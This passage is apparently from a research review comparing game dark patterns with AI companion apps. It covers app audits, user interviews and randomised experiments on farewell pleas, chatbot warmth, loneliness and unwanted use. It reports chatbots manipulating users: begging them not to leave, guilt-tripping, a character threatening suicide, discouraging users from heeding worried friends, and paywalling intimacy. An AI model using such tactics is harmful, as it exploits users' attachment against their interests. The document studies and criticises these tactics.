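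The FTC said that Fortnite's confusing buttons led people to buy things by accident, sometimes while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. It also said that children could run up charges without their parents' agreement. The other $275 million was a penalty for breaking children's privacy law. The FTC said that Epic had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent and had left voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers.

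In January 2025 Cognosphere, the company behind the role-playing game Genshin Impact in the United States, agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC allegations that it unlawfully collected children's data and misled players about their odds of winning rare characters. Players had to convert money through several virtual currencies to open loot boxes, which made it hard to see what a character would cost. Under the settlement, Cognosphere may not sell loot boxes to anyone under 16 without a parent's consent, and must publish the loot box odds and the exchange rates for its virtual currencies.

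The two FTC cases concerned purchases, privacy and odds, not hours of play. A company could follow both settlements and still offer daily rewards, timers and an expiring pass. Both companies settled, so the FTC never had to prove its claims at trial.

### Telling a good feature from a dark one

Designers can reply that people like many of these features. A season pass gives players goals, a timer gives them a natural place to stop, and a team gives them friends to play with. In *Daily Quests or Daily Pests?* (2022), 178 players described the rewards for regular play in their own games. Some said the rewards motivated them, but others said they feared missing out or felt obliged to play. Some Dota 2 players likewise enjoyed its pass, while others found it elitist or too hard to complete without paying.

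Even deceiving players can improve a game. The horror game Eternal Darkness pretends to delete the player's saved progress, which gives her the kind of fright she bought the game for. Many racing games quietly speed up the cars behind a player who is too far ahead, to keep the race close. Because of examples like these, Zagal and colleagues call a design pattern dark only if it works against players' interests and probably happens without their consent.

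To help identify such patterns, they propose asking whether players can tell how much time a game will take, whether they are likely to feel they wasted that time, and whether they would regret what they spent. For social features, they ask whether someone plays mainly because she feels obliged to. It also matters whether a player can ignore a feature. Some Pokémon appear only at night, for example, but a player who goes to bed early can finish the game without them.

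A pass does badly on the question about time if its XP rates fall from one season to the next, because players can't use the last season to judge the new one. A fixed pass with a clear estimate of the hours would do much better.

Zagal and colleagues also argue that a pattern stops being dark once players understand its effects well enough to consent. This seems too generous, because a player may know why a streak works on her and still get out of bed just before midnight to save it. Zagal and colleagues themselves accept that people find it hard to act against biases they know they have.

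Chen, Wang and Xiao note that researchers usually distinguish manipulation from persuasion by its intention, method and effect. The effect depends on the player, so they call for more research from players' point of view. An audit of a game's screens can't show whether a player enjoys a daily quest or resents it.

Removing the deadline from a season pass would be one practical way to test whether it makes people play more. The shooter Helldivers 2 has passes that don't expire, and some Battlefield 6 players have asked for the same, according to Mein-MMO's *Battlefield 6 achieves another victory* (2025). Battlefield 6 gives players one season to finish a pass of more than 100 tiers, which EA's *Battlefield 6* page says is "meant to be completed over the course of a full season". If EA gave half its players a permanent version with the same rewards, any difference in playing time between the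 two groups would be due to the deadline. EA could also ask both groups which version they preferred.

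## Audits of companion apps: the features that sustain attachment and use

Companion apps have copied daily rewards, levels and slot machines from free games. They also have a character tell the user that it missed her, which few games can do. Researchers have studied these features by installing the apps and recording what they find, and by interviewing people who have formed relationships with AI characters. As with the audits of games, neither method measures how much longer a feature keeps people using an app.

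### Five apps, screen by screen

For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues listed more than 130 companion apps from earlier research and a November 2025 search of the Irish and British versions of Google's app store. They kept those that focus on simulating a relationship and let users customise a character in some detail, then chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

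One researcher followed a three-stage script for each app. In the first stage, the researcher opened an account and created a character if the app asked for one. The second covered everything available without paying, including settings, shops, games and a few messages to the character. In the third, the researcher bought some of the app's currency, subscribed, tried the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. The team also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, and then sent the character a message.

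The whole team annotated recordings of the first stage so that everyone understood the method. For the other two stages, two researchers annotated each app independently and then compared their annotations. They sorted the dark patterns into those that hid or distorted information, those that skewed the user's choices, and those that fitted neither group. They also counted features that made a character seem human.

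| App | Information | Choices | Other | All dark patterns | Human-like features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 | 51 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 | 18 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 | 19 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 | 58 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 | 171 |

Most of the information patterns were missing or unclear details, often about what a subscription included. Some were misleading claims, such as that a character had "infinite" memory. More than half of the choice patterns were lopsided designs, typically a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. The "other" group included pop-up ads and rewards for inviting friends.

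The total of 276 is therefore mainly evidence of how the apps sell. A tiny close button may push a user into subscribing, but it doesn't make her talk to her companion for longer. The counts are also a poor way to rank the apps, because researchers have more to annotate in an app with more screens.

The figures also depend on judgement. The paired researchers disagreed about 23 of the 276 dark patterns, often over whether ordinary marketing had become manipulative. They saw each app only as a new user would, and through an account registered as male and looking for female characters. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, so five popular ones may not be typical.

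To see whether users had noticed the same things, the researchers collected 13,984 reviews from Google's app store, written between April 2025 and April 2026. For each type of finding, software selected the 20 reviews of each app that best matched a description of the finding, and the researchers counted how many were relevant. On average, nearly 14 of the 20 were relevant for bugs and poor performance, but only about six for each of the two main groups of dark patterns. Users may not notice a dark pattern, or may describe it in words that the software didn't match. Reviewers praised human-like characters more often than they complained about them, although one called a Nomi character "disturbingly realistic".

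### Levels, daily tasks and slot machines

Replika, Linky and Paradot all give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. All three also have levels that measure the user's "relationship" with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Linky also has daily tasks, leaderboards, slot-machine games and "gacha" games, in which users spend in-app currency on random cards. Linky and Paradot reward users for turning on notifications.

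Elon Musk's company xAI ties affection to time more directly in the companions that come with its Grok chatbot. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, describes tests with teenage accounts between November 2025 and January 2026. Users raised their relationship level by spending time talking to a companion and doing things it "likes", and unlocked clothing for it by keeping up a streak. When a tester asked one companion to talk all night, it agreed at once.

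A relationship level can reward a user simply for talking, while a level in a game usually reflects some skill or progress as well as time. The relationship level also gives the user a number that seems to show how much a character cares about her. In Paradot, this number sometimes jumped without explanation.

Replika rewards people who log in every day for a week, according to *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology. Users can spend the rewards on clothes for the character, furniture for its room or changes to its personality. The report lists 37 dark patterns that could appear in chatbots, in five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading people, reducing their autonomy to increase engagement, simulating emotional connection, and pressing them to pay.

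Joshi and colleagues built this list from research on other products, such as games and social media, and then looked for examples in chatbots. They present the effects on users as hypothetical. Their definition is also very broad. As an example of getting people to share too much, they cite ChatGPT and Claude asking about the size of the room when someone wanted furniture advice. They accept that such questions can be helpful, and useful furniture advice depends on the answers.

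None of these researchers tested whether levels or daily rewards lead people to use companion apps more. It is reasonable to guess that they do, since similar rewards raised activity in the market research app described earlier. But as in games, daily rewards may increase the number of visits more than the total time spent.

HiWaifu has no relationship levels or daily login rewards, but it shows a full-screen video ad that users can't skip every time they open a chat. When they close the chat, it suggests similar characters. This design earns more from someone who switches between ten characters than from someone who talks to one all evening.

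### How the conversation itself can hold people

A short walkthrough of an app can't show what a character is like after six months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, two researchers at the University of Washington interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. After the interviews, which lasted about an hour, 13 participants shared parts of their chat histories in response to prompts, such as one about a bedtime conversation. Most had used companion apps, but six had relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

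Memory made several users feel closer to their companions. One woman said her companion would suddenly mention a small detail she had told him days or much longer before, and she took this as a sign that he cared. Memory can prolong use by making conversations better and by giving people more to lose if they leave. Many users want more of it. Reviewers of Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot complained that characters forgot things they had already explained.

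Simulated feelings can make users feel responsible for a character. Of the 171 human-like features that Rauh and colleagues recorded, 61 suggested that the character had inner states such as emotions or hunger. Another 46 presented it as able to act in the physical world, such as by going out for coffee. Replika's characters keep a "diary" of what they did while the user was away, which gives users something new to read when they return.

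One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what it was worried about, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to the chatbot's supposed fear of losing him. Another participant said her companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and rejected her answer when she swore that she did.

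In the worst case, a Character.AI user wanted to end a relationship with a possessive character, who threatened to kill himself if she left. This frightened her so much that she is now scared to try another AI relationship, so the manipulation drove a customer away. Another user had created the character, modeling him on a book character with a mental illness. The company was still responsible for a chatbot that would make such a threat, but the case isn't evidence that the company planned it.

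*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that human-like cues can produce emotional dependency as well as attachment. Rauh and colleagues also cite findings by Kirk and others that people feel more distress when separated from an AI that seeks a relationship. It is still an inference that this distress leads to longer use.

Ending a reply with a question is a simpler way to keep a conversation going. A Replika user said that every time she wrote something, her companion "had something else to ask me". In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in general assistants, which praise a question, answer it and then offer to do more. Romantic companions could be pushier. When someone mentioned a nine o'clock curfew, one replied, "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt."

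Companies sometimes instruct their chatbots to ask follow-up questions. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes xAI's instructions for a conspiracy-theorist character, which include "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." This shows only what xAI wanted from that one character. Friends also ask each other questions, and a shy user may be grateful for them. The live tests at Chai and Meta didn't isolate the effect of follow-up questions.

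Characters can also start the conversation. Linky sent the researchers dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. It was often unclear whether a message came from a person or a character. All five apps encouraged regular visits, for instance by sending notifications or having the character express worry after an absence.

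In an older game, a notification might tell a player that her crops were ready. While visiting her real boyfriend, one Character.AI user got phone messages asking where she was and why she was with someone else, and she didn't like them. Like Campo's "I miss you" emails, such messages could bring people back, but could also lead them to turn off notifications or delete the app.

Many chatbots let a user who dislikes a reply ask for another. Joshi and colleagues argue that unpredictable replies work as "variable rewards", which keep people going because the next one might be much better. The possibility of a better reply may prolong a single session, but Chai's retention tests suggest that too many bad replies make users less likely to return.

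One woman told Hiniker and colleagues that when her companion begged her not to abandon it, she sometimes pressed the "regenerate" button and then felt bad, as if she had ignored what it said.

### When attachment runs into a paywall

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* calls designs like these "relationship-based deceptive patterns". The term covers interfaces that get people to act in the product's interests rather than their own by exploiting their impulse to build and look after relationships. Hiniker and colleagues, who draw partly on the same interviews, list seven types. A chatbot may bait users into arguments, isolate them from other people, create false intimacy, coax them to keep talking, ask them for care, validate them excessively or make them doubt their own judgement.

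The clearest link to money comes from one woman's account of BIMOBIMO, a companion app that gave her a fixed number of free messages a day. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her and she would have to win him back. She said arguments used up her free messages very quickly, "and then you have to pay for more."

Suppose an app gives a user 50 free messages a day and she normally sends 40, so she never needs to pay. One evening, after she has sent her usual 40, her companion accuses her of not loving him, and she would need another 20 messages to make up. She reaches the limit halfway through the argument, when she least wants to stop. The company now has a good chance of making a sale without having changed its price or its limit.

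This message limit works much like the energy timer in a game such as Candy Crush, but waiting until tomorrow may be harder for this user, who wants to end a quarrel with someone she loves, than for a player who wants to pass a level. A company that sells extra messages profits from her wish to continue, whether or not she spends more hours on the app overall.

BIMOBIMO may not have intended any of this. Jealous lovers are common in fiction, and a language model can produce a quarrel without any data on how many free messages remain. Hiniker and colleagues accept that training a chatbot to make money could produce such patterns without anyone designing them. Many of the sales methods they describe, such as charging extra for a companion that reveals its darkest secrets, are hypothetical.

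Some companies put intimacy behind a paywall. Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that the user couldn't open, according to a complaint that Joshi and colleagues quote. The chatbot then suggested that maybe someday "we'll upgrade to the pro version together". Paradot displayed a message that the character was forming memories, but when a researcher tried to read them, the app offered an upgrade instead. Full access to xAI's companions also requires payment.

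Users don't always resent paying. One interview participant preferred Kindroid because it let him create explicit images, and another thought his companion was worth $40 because it helped his mental health. Selling a feature that someone wants isn't manipulative in itself. The blurred selfie is harder to defend, because the chatbot offered something the user couldn't see and then treated payment as a step in the relationship.

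Games sometimes charge players to keep something they already have. Joshi and colleagues haven't seen a chatbot do this, but they warn that a company could threaten to delete a companion's memories or personality unless the user upgraded.

### Borrowed features and new ones

The table compares the main features with the most similar features in games. "Inferred" means the effect is plausible, but these studies offer no direct evidence of it in companion apps.

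| Feature | Closest equivalent in games | How it could affect use | Evidence of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affection levels | Character levels | Reward more conversation | Inferred |
| Daily rewards and streaks | The same features | Add visits | Inferred |
| Memory | Saved progress | Improves chats and makes leaving harder | Users' accounts |
| Simulated feelings | Virtual pets | Make users feel needed | Users' accounts |
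| Follow-up questions | Prompts to play again | Lengthen conversations | Users' accounts |
| Unprompted messages | Notifications | Add visits | Inferred |
| Alternative replies | Random draws | Lengthen sessions | Inferred |
| Message limits | Energy timers | Shorten sessions unless users pay | Users' accounts |
| Paid intimacy | Locked content | Mainly raises spending | Users' accounts |
| Appeals at a goodbye | No close equivalent | Delay leaving | Tested in experiments |

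Games simulated need before AI companions did. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) compares AI companions to the Tamagotchi, a handheld toy from 1996 with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Children became attached to it even though they knew it wasn't alive. Unlike an AI companion, a Tamagotchi had the same few needs for every owner and couldn't talk with them about whether to stop playing.

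An AI companion can argue against the concerns of a user's friends, and it can draw on what the user has told it to do so. When testers for Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* told companions that their real friends were worried about how much they used the app, the companions discouraged them from listening. A game's designers can make quitting unpleasant, but the game usually can't respond to what a player's friends say.

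Rauh and colleagues also told all five companions that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them "deeply". Linky's and Replika's characters asked for an explanation. Paradot sent a picture of its character with a blank expression, without any message. HiWaifu's character made a slightly guilt-inducing remark and walked away.

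This was one message to each app, and the same character might respond differently the next day. An audit of 1,200 farewells, along with experiments on how people react to them, provides much stronger evidence. A plea can also make a user hesitate without keeping her for good. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. Its farewell made her wonder whether she should, but the relationship still ended. When she logged in again for the study several years later, her companion told her it had missed her.

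## Experiments on whether design prolongs use and what long use does

A chatbot's plea not to leave is one of the few companion app features that researchers have tested in randomised experiments. It keeps people talking, but on average for less than a minute and a half. Longer, four-week trials have varied a chatbot's voice or warmth. These trials are better evidence of how people feel than of how long they would choose to stay, because the researchers largely set the length of each conversation.

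### How often people say goodbye

People don't have to say goodbye to an app before closing it, but when they do, they tell the company they are about to leave. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School calls the goodbye a voluntary signal that a company that makes money from engagement is "tempted to leverage".

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and two colleagues searched chatbot conversations for 60 farewell phrases such as "ttyl" to measure how often people say goodbye. They found one in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot dating from 2008, and in about 12% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being companion app. The rate was also about 12% in an earlier experiment of their own. People said goodbye more often after long conversations, and in some of the longest more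 than half did. None of this data came from Replika, Character.AI or the other big commercial apps, where goodbyes could be more or less common.

### What the apps reply

The researchers then sent 200 farewells to each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four rounds of small talk with a character before the researchers sent a stock phrase such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the answer. The paper's summary calls these "real farewells", but they came from a simulated user on real apps.

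Two of the researchers read every reply and agreed on nearly all of them. They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's. The widely quoted 37% is the average for the five commercial apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Early press reports gave 43%. De Freitas and colleagues don't explain the change, and they still write "nearly half" in their closing discussion.

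Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pleading with them to stay. But it is only one app, and it differs from the others in that it focuses on mental health, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. The absence of pleas there therefore can't establish that the profit motive produces them elsewhere. Chai doesn't fit that explanation well, because it has published a method for choosing replies that keep users typing, yet it had the lowest rate of pleas among the five apps that made them.

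The characters may account for some of the differences. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character may refuse to say goodbye because the user who created it made it jealous. De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the pleas come from. They could come from a developer's instructions, training for engagement, or a model's general tendencies in role-play.

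### How much longer people stay

To find out whether the pleas work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three online experiments with nearly 3,500 American adults (their summary gives 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4, and then had to send a farewell chosen from a menu. Jessie replied with either a kind goodbye or one of five manipulative messages copied from the audit. People could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes.

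The table adds two other results to these. The second column gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which people rated on a 100-point scale how inclined they would be to stop using an app that replied with that tactic.

| Reply to the farewell | Share in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Inclination to quit the app |
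|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or kind goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

In the audit, another 3% of the manipulative replies ignored the farewell. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

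All five pleas kept people longer than the kind goodbye, and the differences were statistically significant. The often repeated claim that manipulation raises engagement "14 times" refers to the number of messages people sent after "one more thing". People who got that reply sent an average of 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 after a kind goodbye. The ratio is high mainly because hardly anyone answers a kind goodbye. The gain in time was 82 seconds, or about 9% of a 15-minute conversation.

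Some of that gain probably has little to do with manipulation. "I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" ends the conversation, but a user who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to send at least one more message. A friendly question about the user's plans for tomorrow would have been a useful extra comparison. If people had stayed for 70 seconds after that question, the emotional pressure would look much less important.

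The setting could have exaggerated or understated the effect. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had less reason to leave than someone who had something else to do. But they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and a person who has confided in the same companion every night for two years might find a plea much harder to refuse.

A rough calculation shows how small the effect is. If people say goodbye in 20% of conversations, the app responds to 37% of those goodbyes with a plea, and each plea adds 40 seconds (about the average for the mix of tactics in the audit), then pleas lengthen the average conversation by 3 seconds. If people said goodbye in every conversation, pleas would add 15 seconds. Unless attached users respond far more strongly than these participants did, pleas can't explain why someone spends two hours a day on a companion app.

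The experiment is still good evidence that design can cause longer use, because the groups differed only in what Jessie wrote after the farewell. A company could also shape the hundreds of other messages a character writes in an evening.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. "One more thing" made them curious, and the more curious participants stayed longer. Angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but didn't stay longer, which suggests that they sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement.

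The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared "one more thing" with a neutral farewell after conversations of either 5 or 15 minutes. "One more thing" kept people talking longer, and it worked equally well after both lengths. Among those who had talked for 15 minutes, it raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 points out of 100 but left expected enjoyment unchanged at about 57.

But curiosity may explain less than the researchers suggest. In their statistical model, curiosity accounts for only 6 or 7 seconds of the extra time in this experiment. If the total gain was close to the 82 seconds in the first experiment, most of it had another cause.

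Politeness could partly explain why people kept writing after a manipulative reply. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the first experiment's conversations in which this happened. In three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it. When Jessie "grabbed" one participant by the arm, the participant replied, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less polite, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?"

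A company that measures engagement by counting messages would record people who say goodbye twice as more engaged.

### What the pleas cost the company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange with an imaginary app. A reply in which the app grabbed the user by the arm raised readers' inclination to quit from 46 points to 74, and a reply with the words "I need you" raised it to 70. Both replies also made them more willing to warn others about the app and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued.

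"One more thing" held people longest and made them no more inclined to quit than a neutral reply did. "You're leaving already?" didn't significantly increase the inclination to quit either. The argument that users will punish manipulation therefore holds for the crude tactics but not for the most effective one.

These ratings are weak evidence about real cancellations. People were judging a fictional app from one message, and even the neutral reply, a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now", scored 46. Someone who pays for a companion she loves may forgive a clingy message or enjoy it.

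De Freitas told Karpas that people "are actually not very good at detecting" the "one more thing" hook. In the experiment, though, participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so people seem able to recognise it when a researcher asks. Recognising the hook may also weaken it, since curiosity does less to keep people in a conversation when they perceive an intention to manipulate them, according to the summary of an April 2026 talk on *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*.

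The mix of tactics in the audit suggests that companies had not tuned their characters' farewells to prolong use. "You're leaving already?" was the most common plea and one of the least effective, while the most effective tactic made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. This fits the idea that many of the pleas come from the way characters talk rather than from a deliberate retention feature.

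### Voice and time

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial, run by MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI, that tested the effect of a chatbot's voice. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also assigned the topic, which was personal, impersonal or up to the participant.

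People used the text version for an average of 4.4 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and the engaging voice for 6.2. Because Fang and colleagues assigned the versions at random, the design caused the difference. Part of the difference may arise simply because listening to an answer takes longer than reading it. Comparing the two voices avoids that problem, and the more expressive one added about 36 seconds a day.

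Personal conversations, the kind most like talking to a companion, averaged 5.1 minutes, compared with 6.0 minutes when people could choose their own subject. The personal subjects were set exercises, such as reflecting on what one is grateful for, and many people would rather talk about something on their mind.

Most participants did roughly what the researchers had asked and then stopped, and the text group averaged less than five minutes. The trial is therefore a weak test of whether an engaging voice would keep someone up late into the night.

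Fang and colleagues also found that, at the end of the study, people who had used ChatGPT with either voice were slightly less lonely than people who had used it with text for the same length of time, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a four-point scale. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. These advantages disappeared among people who used it for longer each day.

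Holding time constant undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because the voices changed how long people talked. Someone who spent six minutes a day with the text version was unusually keen, but six minutes was average for the engaging voice. If keener users tend to be lonelier, the adjustment will make voice look better than it is.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's warmth, a trait closer to what companion apps sell. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers they could add to the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to make it warmer and more personal, or subtract to make it colder and more formal. This gave them five versions of one chatbot. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences,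 and showed interest in getting to know the user, while the coldest did none of these things.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The experiment also varied whether people discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. The main comparison is between the versions warmer than the ordinary model and those colder than it.

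After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the warm chatbots a little less engaging with each session and slowly found the cold ones more engaging. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. People with warm chatbots scored 6 points higher on average, and the difference grew over the month. At the end, they also scored about 6 points higher on interest in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues questioned a separate group of 1,506 people a month after a single conversation and found no such effect.

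Psychologists distinguish "liking" something (enjoying it) from "wanting" it (feeling driven to have it again). The two usually rise and fall together, but in addictions people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of their participants as showing this pattern with the chatbot. They estimated that one more person would show it for every 23 who used a warm version rather than a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm chatbot also discussed emotional matters.

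They call these figures a "number needed to harm", a medical term that is too strong here. A participant could fall into the group because her enjoyment fell slightly and her sadness rose slightly over four weeks. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and someone can be sorry to lose a pleasant routine without being dependent on it. Far more people, 45%, came to both like and want the chatbot more.

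Kirk and colleagues also included a small test of behaviour. At the end of the study, people could say a last goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did, even though it took extra time. They were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had talked to the chatbot only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one conversation or twenty. The warm versions as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

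The researchers set the number and length of the sessions, so none of this measures whether warmth prolongs use. In the audits of companion apps, it was only an inference that distress at parting leads people to come back more. Kirk and colleagues have made it more plausible by showing that a design can increase both the distress and the stated wish for more. Researchers still need to let people talk for as long as they like and time them.

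People in their study liked a moderately warm chatbot most and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the most appealing level of warmth. Memory mattered much less than interviews with companion users suggest. Participants easily noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but it made no difference to how much they liked it. Twenty short chats may be too few to build up a history that participants would miss.

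Because the appeal fades, short tests such as Meta's, which lasted seven days, could lead a company to choose a warm version that users would like only slightly better a month later.

### Whether longer use makes people lonelier

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier than those who spent less, and they saw less of other people. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and had more trouble controlling their use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores.

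This is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the subject but let people decide how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier because of the breakup. Adjusting for starting scores can't correct for something that happened later.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

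Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, examined ordinary customers' conversations alongside the trial. Software searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of, for example, loneliness or dependence, and no one read them. The study compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

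The software found emotional signs more often in power users' conversations, and a small number of people accounted for a large share of those signs. But when 4,076 users answered a survey, the two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend and to be upset if its voice or personality changed, though only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey was an optional pop-up on the website, and voice mode had first come out on phones, so the survey may have missed some of the people who talked to ChatGPT most.

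Comparing the two studies shows that customer data can mislead. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, those with voice ended up slightly less dependent than those with text, at least among people who talked for the same length of time. Yet in an early sample of real conversations, most of the emotional signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. Customers who want an emotional conversation probably choose to have it aloud, which could explain the gap even if voice doesn't make people emotional about a chatbot.

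Kirk and colleagues offer better evidence on well-being, because they randomly assigned the feature they studied. After a month, warm and cold chatbots produced no detectable difference in people's emotional health, a measure that combined depression, anxiety and general well-being. There was also no clear difference in loneliness and social contact. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average effects. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, but that benefit shrank over the month.

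People who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health at the end than people who discussed politics. Their emotional health was no worse than that of people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the emotional conversations may have had no effect. Either way, a month of daily talks about personal problems didn't make the average participant feel better. The participants were members of the general public using a general-purpose chatbot, and someone isolated or in crisis could respond quite differently.

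In a newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, met more people face to face and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was small, but it remained two weeks after they had gone back to using AI.

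About 84% of these people said they used AI mainly to be productive, so most weren't looking for company from a chatbot. Without it, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to ChatGPT. So AI use may reduce contact with others even when the product wasn't designed to create attachment and people don't talk to it for hours.

Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks, and some may have made an extra effort to see friends. The trial tested giving up AI entirely rather than cutting down from three hours to one. Its result may not apply to companion apps, because a lonely person who loses a companion may have nobody else to talk to, unlike an office worker who can ask a colleague instead of ChatGPT.

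### Estimating how much use is unwanted

A person can spend longer on an app than she wants to without becoming lonelier, so measures of well-being will miss some unwanted use. Economists can estimate unwanted use directly by offering people some control over their future behaviour and seeing whether they take it.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and let some of them set daily time limits for themselves on a group of apps that included Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The limits took effect the next day. People who had the option cut their use by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over the following weeks. Someone who is happy with her habits has no reason to set a strict limit, so they had apparently expected to spend longer on the apps than they wanted to.

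The researchers paid another group to use the apps less for a few weeks. These people cut back by almost an hour a day and continued to use the apps somewhat less after the payments stopped, which suggests that ordinary use is partly habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song combined the results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That is higher than 16% partly because unwanted use today strengthens the habit, which increases use tomorrow.

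The same method would work for companion apps. Suppose a company's users averaged 60 minutes a day, and it offered adjustable limits to a random half of them. Use then fell to 51 minutes in that half and didn't change in the other. At least some of the 9-minute difference would be time that people had decided in advance they didn't want to spend. If the company then removed its daily rewards for half of each group, it could also test whether those rewards produce unwanted time in particular.

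The method uses people's own plans as the standard, which has drawbacks. Someone devoted to her companion might set no limit, even if she was losing sleep and friends over it. Another person might set a strict limit because she is embarrassed about a habit that does her good. But the method would help separate users who stay because they want to from those who wish they had left.

### Untested ages and hours

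None of these experiments measured how many hours a day people spent on a commercial companion app. De Freitas and colleagues used an app they had built, Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT, and Kirk and colleagues used a modified version of Llama. Companies can record hours in their own live tests, but their published chatbot results don't include users' well-being.

Use was also low by the standards of companion apps. The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 28 minutes a day, less than a quarter of the two hours that Character.AI has long given as its average. A trend found between 1 and 28 minutes a day can't safely be extended to someone who chats all evening. The harm might level off with heavier use, or begin only when the app starts to replace sleep.

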